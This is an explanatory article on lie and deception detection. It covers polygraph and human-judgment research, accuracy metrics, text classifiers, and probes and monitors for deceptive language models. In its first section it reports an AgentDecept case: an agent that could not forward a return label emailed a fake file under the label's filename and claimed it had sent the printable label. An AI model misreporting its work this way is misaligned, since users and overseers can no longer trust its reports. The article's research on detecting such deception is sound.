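# Can machines detect deception and hostile intent? What lie detection research predicts

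## What is being inferred, and how a detector is scored

Deception detection is the attempt to tell from outward signs when a person or a machine is trying to make someone believe a falsehood. Courts leave the task largely to jurors, who watch how a witness behaves. Police forces and security agencies also use the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response while an examiner asks questions. Since the early 2020s, AI researchers have also built detectors for language models, some of which analyze a model's internal computations instead of its words.

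Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people and polygraphs detect lies. Whether their results predict how well newer machines will work depends on what each detector infers and how researchers count its errors.

### Lies, deception and hostile intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person so that the other person will believe it. Deception is broader, covering any attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver takes to be false, with or without a statement. A householder who packs a bag as if for a holiday, hoping to catch a thief, is practising deception. So is someone who silently points a traveller the wrong way, an example that Vartapetiance and Gillam (2012) use in *I Don't Know Where He is Not* to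 distinguish deception from lying. Many philosophers reserve the verb "deceive" for attempts that succeed, but a detector also has to catch attempts that fail.

Neither definition depends on whether the statement is true. A politician who sincerely but wrongly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and says so, has said something false but has not lied. Now suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him the night before and is trying to deceive John. An actor on stage who speaks a line he knows to be false is not lying, because he does not want the audience to believe it. But if he speaks a scripted line about life being too short in order to convince the audience that he really is dying, the traditional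 definition makes it a lie.

A liar can even tell the truth by accident. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he believes his comrade is not hiding. The comrade is there, so the prisoner's lie is true. A machine that checked every sentence against a perfect encyclopaedia would wrongly clear Mary and the prisoner and wrongly flag the politician and the actor. The cases differ in what the speaker believes and what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and nobody can observe either one directly.

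Some philosophers drop the second requirement, the intent to deceive. On their view, a guilty witness who faces overwhelming evidence and says "I did not do it" is lying, even with no hope of convincing anyone. AI researchers have used both definitions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, and notes that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Taken literally, the study's definition would count the actor as lying.

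Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on a narrower category they call strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to create a false belief because doing so serves a goal. They use a series of examples to distinguish it from error, reflex and role-play. A stick insect's body misleads predators, but the insect does not intend to mislead them. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden is harder to classify, because it may have a model of its owner's mind or may just have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to habit. For AI systems, *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which evaluators vary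 the system's incentives and oversight and see whether the deception changes. All this assumes that an AI system has beliefs and goals in the relevant sense, which is disputed.

Other researchers avoid the assumption by judging conduct alone. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) uses a definition that is agnostic about beliefs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simulated errands, such as returning a purchase and forwarding the return label, and had a language model compare each agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had done. One agent could not forward the label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The label the study applied most often, falsification, requires only an explicit claim that the record contradicts, so a careless agent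 and a scheming one can receive the same label. A detector trained on these labels learns to find false reports. That is useful to a user who relies on the reports and may not care what the agent believed, but it is a different target from Smith and colleagues'.

Hostile intent is a person's or system's present purpose to do harm later. It need not involve any statement, and the event that would confirm it has not happened yet and may never happen, because people change their minds or someone stops them. The closest parallel in the polygraph literature is the screening of job applicants, which in effect uses the test to predict future security violations. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an expert committee in the United States, found no plausible theory linking evidence of one kind of past behaviour, such as drug use, to future behaviour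 of another kind, such as revealing secrets. The committee also knew of no study that compared applicants' scores with their later violations.

When a detector's target is vague, the same results can count as successes or errors. The US Department of Energy screened employees with a polygraph test for espionage and sabotage, and 85 of the first 2,000 showed a "significant response". All 85 then admitted to minor infractions, and the department cleared them. The program's representatives called the test highly accurate. The National Research Council pointed out that if the test was meant to detect spies, these were 85 false alarms, unless someone was still hiding something serious. If it was meant to detect any infraction, they were 85 successes, but it had probably missed a great many others, since the council's committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has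 committed at least one.

### What the detector has to go on

A detector that cannot observe beliefs must rely on cues, which are observable features that differ on average between lies and truths. Vartapetiance and Gillam group human cues into visual (posture, movement, the face), vocal (pitch, pauses) and verbal (the words themselves). A written statement has only verbal cues. Physiology is another source of cues. The usual theory of the polygraph is that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes bodily arousal, which the instrument records. Each step can fail, and a truthful person who is terrified of a false accusation may produce the same chart as a liar.

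A monitor can read an AI system's output, which may include written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and a log of its actions, and can also ask the system questions. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote 48 yes/no questions that did not depend on the particular lie. They asked the model each one directly after a suspect conversation, resetting the conversation between questions, which is impossible with a human suspect. They then used a simple classifier to predict from the pattern of answers whether the model had lied.

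The third kind of access is to a model's internals, and its only close human counterpart is brain scanning. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use them to separate lies from truths. Sometimes the model they probe is different from the one suspected of deceiving. Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts of Google's Gemini agents through a second, openly available model and probed that one. This is more like recording a reader's reaction to a transcript than looking inside the agent that wrote it.

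### The standard experiment

Scoring any of these detectors requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which cases were deceptive. Psychologists mostly get it through experiments, by arranging for some people, the senders, to lie and to tell the truth. Other people, the receivers, watch, listen to or read the statements and say which were lies.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, collected 206 reports of such experiments, the earliest from 1941, with 24,483 receivers in 384 separate groups. In a typical study, 41 receivers judged 16 messages, each from a different sender and about 52 seconds long. Most receivers were college students judging strangers on video with sound, and Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that gave receivers training or technical aids. In 343 of the 384 groups, exactly half the messages were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity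 Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, calls this even split "ubiquitous". The split is convenient because a receiver who guesses can expect to get 50% right, but it is chosen by the experimenter. Criminal suspects may come close to an even split between liars and truth-tellers, but the staff of a weapons laboratory presumably do not.

AI researchers use almost the same design. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one twice, once with instructions that encouraged honesty and once with instructions that induced a lie. Half the answers were again meant to be lies. The prompts take the place of the experimenter, the model is the sender and the detector is the receiver.

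### Scoring the guesses

Most detectors produce a score and flag every case above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either rate alone is little evidence of how well a detector works. The National Research Council reviewed laboratory polygraph studies, and in those with a false positive rate of roughly 10%, the test caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of the guilty.

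The committee worked through one hypothetical detector at three thresholds, a "friendly" one that flags few people, a "suspicious" one that flags many, and a "balanced" one between them. On 100 lies and 100 truths, its rates give these average counts:

| Threshold | Lies flagged (of 100) | Truths flagged (of 100) | Percent correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50 | 12 | 69% | 81% |
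| Balanced | 72.5 | 27.5 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Suspicious | 88 | 50 | 69% | 64% |

At the friendly threshold, the detector correctly classifies 50 lies and 88 truths, or 138 of 200 statements (69%). It flags 62 statements, of which 50 are lies, so its precision (the share of flagged statements that are deceptive) is 81%. The suspicious threshold also classifies 138 statements correctly, so percent correct doesn't show that the friendly threshold misses half the lies and the suspicious one flags half the truths.

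The table also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are deceptive. Keep the same detector and suppose that only 100 statements in 1,000 are lies. The friendly threshold now flags 50 lies and 108 truths. Percent correct rises to 84%, and precision drops to 32%. The suspicious threshold flags 88 lies and 450 truths, for 54% correct and a precision of 16%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90% correct and would beat them both. Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

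percent correct = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × (1 − FPR)

precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

Percent correct is thus an average of the success rates on lies and on truths, weighted by the base rate. It stays the same as the base rate changes only at the balanced threshold, where the two success rates are equal. Even at that threshold, precision falls as lies get rarer, from 72.5% to about 23% in this example.

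Thresholds vary a good deal in practice, often without anyone saying so. The National Research Council describes a 1981 study by Szucko and Kleinmuntz in which six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts, half of them from guilty subjects, on an eight-point scale of confidence. With the same cutoff applied to everyone, the most cautious interpreter would have accused 27% of the innocent subjects and the most liberal 76%. Bond and DePaulo found a similar pattern among untrained judges. Groups that caught more lies recognised fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), and they concluded that studies differ mainly in how readily people judge statements to be lies, and much less in how well they tell lies from truths. Polygraph examiners can also change their measured accuracy by calling charts inconclusive. The share of inconclusive calls ranged from 0 to 50% in nine government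 datasets, and an examiner who leaves the hard cases out of the count will look very accurate.

The usual remedy is a measure that covers every threshold. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, which engineers developed for radar and sonar. The area under this curve is the AUROC, which the polygraph reviewers call the accuracy index. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and it is not the percentage of correct verdicts. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.8 but gets 72.5% of verdicts right at its balanced threshold, and the committee's equivalent figure for an AUROC of 0.9 is 81.8%.

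AUROC can also be misleading because it averages over thresholds nobody would use. A monitor that reads thousands of honest messages a day needs a very low false positive rate, and a detector with a high AUROC may still miss many deceptive messages at that rate. The falsification probe that Zhang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns in a conversation, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained a falsification. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Small errors in setting the threshold also matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that calibrated the threshold, after which the same probe caught 73.2%.

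## The view that lying leaves too faint a trace to read

Lie detection may be hard mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave almost alike. If so, neither a more skilled judge nor a machine analyzing the same faces and words would do much better. Supporters of this view start from how badly people detect lies unaided, but their stronger argument concerns why people do badly.

### How well people do

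In 292 of the groups that Bond and DePaulo collected, receivers judged whether each message was a lie or the truth, and they were right 54% of the time on average. Where results for truths and lies were reported separately, receivers recognised 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but much of that spread is due to chance. Scores varied widely among groups that made few judgments, while the group that made the most (161 people judging 64 messages each) scored 54.3%. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard deviation between studies was only 4.5 percentage points.

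People have some ability to detect lies, and they reliably beat chance. Measured against the differences between judges, the effect is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But a reliable effect can still be nearly useless for deciding whether one speaker is lying. Bond and DePaulo also report that truths seem more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57.

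Seeing the speaker hardly helped people detect lies. Those who only heard the messages were right 53.0% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who also saw the speaker and 50.5% for those who watched silent video. In experiments that compared media directly, people did worse with silent video than with a written transcript. When the video showed only the face, they had essentially no ability to tell lies from truths. This is discouraging for attempts to read lies from faces, although it shows only what people can get from a face.

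Receivers also called about 56% of messages true, although half were lies. Levine, the communication researcher behind truth-default theory, measures this truth bias as the share of all messages a judge calls honest, and has always found it above half. According to the theory, people presume others are honest unless something makes them doubt it. One result is that judges are more accurate on truths than on lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, the 2025 reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines truth bias, the veracity effect and what the even split between lies and truths implies.

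The 54% figure depends on that split. If 900 of 1,000 statements were true instead, judges with the same rates would recognise 552 of the truths and 48 of the lies. They would be right 60% of the time without being any more perceptive. They would also accuse 348 honest speakers while catching those 48 liars, so only 12% of their accusations would be right, compared with 10% if they accused people at random.

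Experiments support the first part of this arithmetic. Serota, Park and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly with that share, with an average correlation of 0.61. The relation may be messier outside the laboratory. Bond and DePaulo point out that judges have hunches about how common lying is in a given setting, and that liars who can choose where to lie should prefer places where people are trusting.

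### How small the differences in behaviour are

Judges might score poorly because they miss the trace, so researchers have to measure the behaviour itself to find out whether the trace is faint. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues pooled 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no relation to lying. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarizes the results. Liars spoke for a shorter time, gave fewer details and told somewhat less plausible stories. Their pupils were more dilated and their voices higher. Fidgeting and blushing were not systematically linked to lying. Across 32 samples, eye contact had a correlation of 0.00 with lying. Yet a survey in 58 countries found that in 51 of them the most common belief about liars concerned their gaze.

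The amount of detail is one of the better cues, with a correlation of −0.20. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a randomly chosen truth-teller will give more details than a randomly chosen liar only about 61% of the time. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, cite a larger difference of 0.55 standard deviations, which would raise the figure to about 65%. They call the total number of details the best of the frequently studied verbal cues, but add that practitioners often say it is no use to them. Interviewers might struggle with it because a talkative liar can give more details than a quiet truth-teller.

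Even these modest figures may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (Luke, 2019) used simulations to show that publication bias, small samples and small numbers of estimates could have greatly inflated many published cue effects. In a study of 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.2, the study will usually find no significant difference and may go unpublished, and any significant result will be at least three times too large. Averaging the published studies then exaggerates the effect, and the risk is especially high for cues that only a few researchers have examined.

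Levine makes a harsher version of the complaint, calling cue research a "poster child" for the replication crisis in social science. He objects to models that researchers fit closely to one sample and rarely test on another. His objection matters for machine learning because a machine learning system is also a model fitted to a sample, usually with far more cues to choose from.

Experts disagree about which cues to deception hold up. Luke, MacGiolla and colleagues (2023), in *What Have We Learned About Cues to Deception?*, surveyed 50 active deception researchers about which cues work, what makes them stronger or weaker, and why they arise. The only point on which more than 80% agreed was that gaze aversion is not generally diagnostic of deception. Some of these researchers may still be right about a particular cue, but a vendor who builds a product around one cannot say that the field endorses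 it.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Judges may score only 54% because they rely on the wrong cues, as the folklore about shifty eyes suggests, or because even the right cues reveal little. In the first case, a machine that used the right cues could do far better, but weak cues would limit the machine too.

Hartwig and Bond separated the explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. It applies whenever someone judges a hidden fact from imperfect signs, as a doctor does when diagnosing an illness from symptoms. The model splits the judge's accuracy into three parts:

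- **Predictability of lying.** Take a set of measured cues and find the weighted combination that best predicts who is lying. The correlation between its predictions and the facts is *R*(lie). It shows how much the cues reveal, whoever is judging.
- **Predictability of verdicts.** Use the same cues to predict whom the judges will call a liar. The correlation between these predictions and the actual verdicts is *R*(verdict). It is high if judges respond to the cues consistently.
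- **Matching.** Correlate the two sets of predictions. The result, *G*, is 1 if judges weight the cues exactly as they should, and falls as they rely on the wrong ones.

If whatever the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about the verdicts, accuracy is the product of the three:

accuracy = *R*(lie) × *R*(verdict) × *G*

Accuracy here is the correlation between verdicts and facts. Hartwig and Bond took its value, 0.21, from the 2006 meta-analysis. They estimated *R*(lie) at 0.36 from 59 samples of senders and *R*(verdict) at 0.63 from 30 samples. They could not calculate *G* from individual studies, so they solved the equation for it, dividing 0.21 by 0.36 × 0.63 to get 0.93, which means that the judges' weighting of the cues was close to ideal.

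With the equation one can also ask what would happen if a single part improved:

| Situation | Accuracy (correlation) |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.21 |
| Judges weight the cues perfectly | 0.23 |
| Judges respond to the cues with perfect consistency | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.36 |
| Cues as revealing as in other fields, judges unchanged | 0.47 |

The last row sets *R*(lie) to 0.80, the average that other researchers found across 249 lens model studies of judgments about things other than deception. Correcting the judges' choice of cues gains almost nothing. Greater consistency helps more, and a machine would have that advantage because it applies the same weights every time. But the largest gain comes from more reliable cues to lying, which better judgment can't provide.

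Hartwig and Bond checked the result against 57 individual cues, comparing each cue's correlation with actual lying to its correlation with being called a liar. The stronger a cue's relation to lying, the more judges tended to rely on it (a correlation of 0.59). When a cue's two correlations differed significantly, judges had usually been right about the direction of its relation to lying but had relied on it too heavily. The number of details, for instance, correlated at −0.20 with lying and at −0.37 with being called a liar. Judges relied on eight cues that had no significant relation to lying, but they never got a cue backwards.

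People who say that liars look away can still be using the right cues, because they seem not to know how they judge. Their verdicts were only weakly related to eye contact (−0.15) and depended more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent and whether the story was plausible. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people what they look for, which may be why the idea that people use the wrong cues seemed so convincing.

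The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because it combines averages from different sets of studies and depends on the assumption about unexplained variation. Hartwig and Bond note that if the unexplained parts are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, *G* falls to somewhere between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, weighting the cues perfectly would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.27, so weak cues remain the larger problem. A more serious limitation for predictions about machines is that *R*(lie) covers only the cues that researchers thought to measure, so the estimate of 0.36 misses any other traces that lying leaves.

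### Stakes, experts and training

Critics of this research have long complained that laboratory lies are trivial, because a student who misstates an opinion for an experimenter has far less to fear than a murderer who calls the emergency services. Markey and colleagues (2022) report that single cues have a median correlation with deception of 0.05 in everyday interactions, but they give reasons to expect stronger cues in emergency calls about homicides. Lies about serious wrongdoing may produce stronger cues, and the strong emotions that go with such calls are difficult to fake. The calls also usually come soon after the event, leaving less time to plan a lie. This should make deception easier to detect, because Bond and DePaulo found unplanned lies easier to detect than planned ones.

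Some evidence in the 2003 meta-analysis supports the critics. When DePaulo and colleagues separated studies by how motivated the speakers were, liars and truth-tellers differed in vocal pitch by 0.59 standard deviations among the highly motivated, while the difference among the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in 20 studies that deliberately varied motivation, receivers were only slightly better at telling motivated liars from motivated truth-tellers than at telling unmotivated ones apart (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). Comparisons between studies showed no such gain.

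Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that someone who badly wants to be believed may look anxious whether or not they are lying. High stakes can therefore make honest people look less truthful too. In silent video, viewers judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful, but 47% of motivated ones.

The most direct test of the objection uses real lies. In *Cry Me a River* (2012), ten Brinke and Porter coded 74,731 frames of television footage of 78 people pleading for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered that relative. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, four signs together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language) predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. The critics had expected this kind of result when the stakes were high.

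*Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues, 2025) then tested the cues on new cases. It was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the results existed. Only some of the cues reappeared, and overall they predicted truthfulness no better than chance. This removes what looked like the best evidence that high-stakes lies are readable, though one failed replication with one kind of lie does not prove that they are unreadable. It also shows how far an accuracy of 90% can fall on new people, even when the setting stays the same.

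Psychologists have also tested professionals. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts, such as police officers, judges and customs officials, judged the same messages as ordinary people. Across 20 comparisons, the experts did no better, with a difference of −0.025 standard deviations. In the wider literature, experts were more suspicious than ordinary people and still got fewer than 55% of verdicts right. However, they were judging recordings or brief encounters without their usual tools, and an investigator who can check a story or plan the questions is doing a different task.

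A few people might still have a gift for detecting lies that doesn't show in the averages. Some people do score high, but a few would do so by chance. If all 41 receivers in a typical study tossed coins to judge its 16 messages, we would expect one or two to get at least 12 right (75%). To show a gift, a person would have to keep scoring well on new messages. According to Hartwig and Bond, a 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo concluded that people barely differ in their ability to detect deceit.

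A large industry sells lessons in reading nonverbal cues (Levine, 2018), but such training has a poor record. In the studies that Hartwig and Bond cite, teaching people about valid cues, or telling them which of their verdicts were right, did little or nothing to improve their accuracy. In one experiment, judges improved slightly after training in real cues and also after bogus training in cues unrelated to lying, perhaps because any training makes people try harder. The lens model explains these results well, since people who already use the right cues can't gain much from lessons in them, at least when the cues are this weak.

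A more hopeful proposal is that judges should rely on the single best cue and ignore the rest. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, rechecked two of the studies behind it and reproduced the effect on accuracy in only one. If the proposal holds up, it would fit the lens model's middle rows, since a judge who follows one simple rule is at least consistent, but it would not make the cue itself any stronger.

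### What a machine would have to work with

Taken at face value, the lens model predicts that a machine would detect lies better than people do, but still not very well. If it measured the usual cues, weighted them ideally and applied those weights consistently, its scores would correlate at 0.36 with whether the statements were lies. That is equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.71, or about 65% correct on an even split of lies and truths. If one statement in ten were a lie, about 17% of the statements the machine flagged would be lies, compared with 12% of those flagged by people.

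Hartwig and Bond's 59 samples varied widely around the average. The middle half of the values of *R*(lie) ran from 0.24 to 0.65, and a correlation of 0.65 would mean an AUROC of nearly 0.9. So a developer who reports a high score on one set of recordings has not necessarily made a mistake. But the system may score lower on people whose recordings the developer did not use to build it, as happened with the televised pleas.

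This view is weakest on signals that people cannot perceive. Judges watching a video cannot measure skin conductance or tiny changes in timing, and researchers who code behaviour by hand record only what they have decided to look for. Human failure therefore does not limit how well a machine with other sensors could do. But it does remove a common argument for such machines, that people fail through bias or ignorance and a computer would detect what they overlook. Someone still has to show that there is a signal to detect. The experiments offer even less guidance on hostile intent, because the senders mostly lied about attitudes or about things they had seen or done, and seldom about their plans.

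None of these numbers carries over to AI systems that deceive. Hartwig and Bond give two reasons why human cues are weak: people lie often enough to be practised at it, and both liars and truth-tellers are trying to seem credible. Something like the second reason could apply to a language model if its training rewards text that readers find convincing, whether or not it is true. A monitor that reads only the model's answers might then have similarly weak cues to work with. Experiments on human senders can't test this analogy. A developer can also inspect the model's activations, and how people look and sound when they lie is no evidence of how clearly a lie shows up there. The lens model's first quantity, how well the available signals predict lying, has to be measured again for each kind of access to the model.

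## The view that machines can combine cues people miss

Supporters of automated lie detection mostly accept that no single cue reveals much. They argue that many weak cues together can reveal a good deal, and that machines combine them better than people do. A machine can learn from thousands of labelled statements how much weight to give each cue, and it doesn't get tired or distracted. The evidence partly supports this view for lies told in words.

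### How weak cues add up

Suppose that liars' and truth-tellers' scores on some cue form two bell curves of the same width, with centres *g* standard deviations apart. If lies and truths are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the centres, at a distance of *g*/2 from each. The share of correct verdicts is then

accuracy = Φ(*g*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, use this formula to turn earlier findings into percentages. For the single verbal cues that older word-counting software measured, *g* was 0.26, which gives an accuracy of 55.2%. That is hardly better than the 54% that people manage unaided. A better cue, the presence of details that someone could check, has a *g* of 0.49 and gives 59.7%.

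If cues were independent, *k* cues of equal strength *g* would together separate lies from truths by *g* × √*k*. Thirteen cues with a *g* of 0.26 would then give 68% accuracy, and about 97 would give 90%. But real cues overlap. People who speak for less time usually give fewer details too, so measuring the length of an answer adds little if a machine already counts details.

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, measured how well combinations of cues predict lying. They collected 144 samples of liars and truth-tellers, with 26,866 messages, in which researchers had predicted lying from at least two cues. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with whether people were actually lying. However, the researchers had fitted their equations to the same messages they were predicting, which inflated the correlation. Hartwig and Bond estimated that it would fall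 to 0.42 on new messages. That is equivalent to a difference of 0.93 standard deviations between liars and truth-tellers, and an accuracy of about 68%.

This is a real improvement on 54%, but adding cues does not seem to raise accuracy further. The studies used anywhere from 2 to 255 cues, and those with more did no better. The mixture of visible, vocal and verbal cues made no difference either. In the 114 samples where Hartwig and Bond could find the figure, the strongest single cue correlated with lying at 0.43, not far below the 0.52 for all the cues together. Researchers can identify that cue only after seeing the results, so 0.43 overstates how well it would work on new people. Highly motivated lies, most of them told to cover up a crime, were no easier to detect than trivial ones.

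### Training a text classifier

Hartwig and Bond left out machine learning, which can use far more features than a human coder could count. Loconte and colleagues cover it in a review of 25 years of research on detecting lies from text, which includes 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers.

To build a text classifier, researchers first collect written or transcribed statements and label each one as true or deceptive. They then convert the text into numbers. The simplest way is to count pronouns, named places or how often each word occurs. A newer way uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, they train a model on these numbers. A logistic regression, one of the simplest models, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is a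 lie. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

Finally, the researchers test the classifier on statements it was not trained on. Most use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been tested on. A stricter method is to test the classifier on a different dataset.

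Loconte and colleagues pooled the 3,653 classifiers for which they had enough information, from 161 reports and 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% on an even split of lies and truths, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. Predicted accuracy rose to 83.6% when nine in ten statements were of the same kind, but a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90%.

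They then estimated how accuracy varies with the choices researchers make, holding the other choices constant. The percentages here average over the datasets as they were, including uneven ones, so most of them are above 74.4%:

| Choice | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | |
| Experimenter can verify each statement | 82.2% |
| Experimenter assigns people to lie but cannot verify statements | 87.9% |
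| Researcher infers lies from a plausible proxy, such as a court's decision | 77.0% |
| **Data source** | |
| Offline experiment | 62.0% |
| Online experiment | 80.5% |
| Naturally occurring online text | 83.1% |
| **Model** | |
| Simple statistical model | 79.9% |
| Transformer, usually fine-tuned for the task | 83.4% |
| Large language model, usually just prompted | 78.7% |
| **Test** | |
| Cross-validation within one dataset | 81.1% |
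| Different dataset | 76.4% |

Fine-tuned transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models given further training on labelled lies and truths, scored 3.5 percentage points higher than simple statistical models. Large language models did slightly worse than the simple models, but that estimate comes from only 12 reports. Embeddings improved on older linguistic measures by just 1.5 points. The choice of dataset mattered far more than any of these differences. Loconte and colleagues found that, after allowing for all the choices in the table, differences between datasets accounted for 87% of the remaining variation.

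The most worrying figure is the 62.0% for offline experiments, which include the controlled laboratory studies that psychologists prefer. It is uncertain (the interval runs from 45.4% to 75.6%), and Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they supply more training data. But online data can also make the task too easy. The most frequently reused datasets, which appear in a quarter of the reports, combine genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones that researchers paid crowdworkers to write. A classifier can score well on them by telling TripAdvisor users from crowdworkers, even if it detects nothing about lying. Fake reviews are the most common topic, at 42% of reports. A police force analyzing interviews should probably expect results below the pooled average.

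Only 36 of the 289 reports relied entirely on lies that the researchers could verify. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher where researchers assigned people to lie but couldn't check their statements, possibly because the instructions separate lies from truths more clearly than everyday life does. For labels based on weak evidence, such as other people's impressions, the regression gives an accuracy of 12.8%. That figure isn't realistic, because reversing such a classifier's verdicts would make them right 87% of the time. Nearly all of these labels are in naturally occurring online data, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source.

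Classifiers scored 4.7 points lower on average when tested on a different dataset, but researchers had run this test on only 24% of them. The average drop is modest, but some drops are much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which a classifier that could detect false opinions failed on false statements of intention.

### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that lie detection accuracy has hit a ceiling of 70–75%. Their main evidence is that unrelated methods have similar accuracy. Trained coders who rate the content of statements by hand are about 70% accurate. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding are about 71% accurate, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Combinations of cues reach 68% and automated classifiers 74%. Newer text classifiers are also not much better than older ones, despite 25 years of advances in machine learning.

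However, 74.4% is an average, so it can't show where the limit is. The narrow confidence interval around it only means that the researchers know the average fairly precisely. Their estimates of how much results vary imply that about two-thirds of reported accuracies should fall between 54% and 88%. The high scores may come from real success, luck or datasets with giveaways like the hotel reviews, and the average doesn't show which.

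The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Loconte and colleagues note that researchers have often validated the manual methods on small samples, using the same statements to build the method and to test it. That inflates the manual figures, while the hotel reviews inflate the automated ones. Wrong labels lower measured accuracy, because even a perfect detector would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with one. With errors in both directions, several methods could score near 70% even if there is no natural limit there.

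Loconte and colleagues come close to limiting the claim to current methods when they call the ceiling "unlikely to be lifted by current research conventions". They propose a large multilingual collection of lies and a model trained on all of it, which would make little sense if they thought that words could reveal no more. So 70–75% is a fair guess at what a classifier can get from a single statement with the data researchers now have. We don't know whether better data would raise it.

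### Language models as untrained judges

Anyone can now paste a statement into a chatbot and ask whether it is a lie. A chatbot used this way has not been trained on labelled lies from the relevant setting, and it does much worse than models that have.

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, report 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. It did best on statements about friends, judging 57.7% correctly and calling 71.7% true. But when the recordings showed people being interrogated about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), Michigan State University's account of the research, reports that in one study the model was right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths,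 its overall accuracy would be about 53%.

This kind of bias lowers accuracy most when most people are honest. When Markowitz and Levine used a realistic proportion of lies, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% in interviews where human judges are right more than 70% of the time.

The model might have lacked expertise, so the same researchers supplied some in a later study. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) took 700 statements from five published datasets and had four language models judge each one under seven theories of deception. Every prompt summarized the principles of one theory. In half the runs, software also searched the theory's main publications and added the six most relevant passages to the prompt. Across 39,200 judgments, accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. Adding passages didn't help, but because every prompt included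 a theory, the study doesn't show how the models would do without one.

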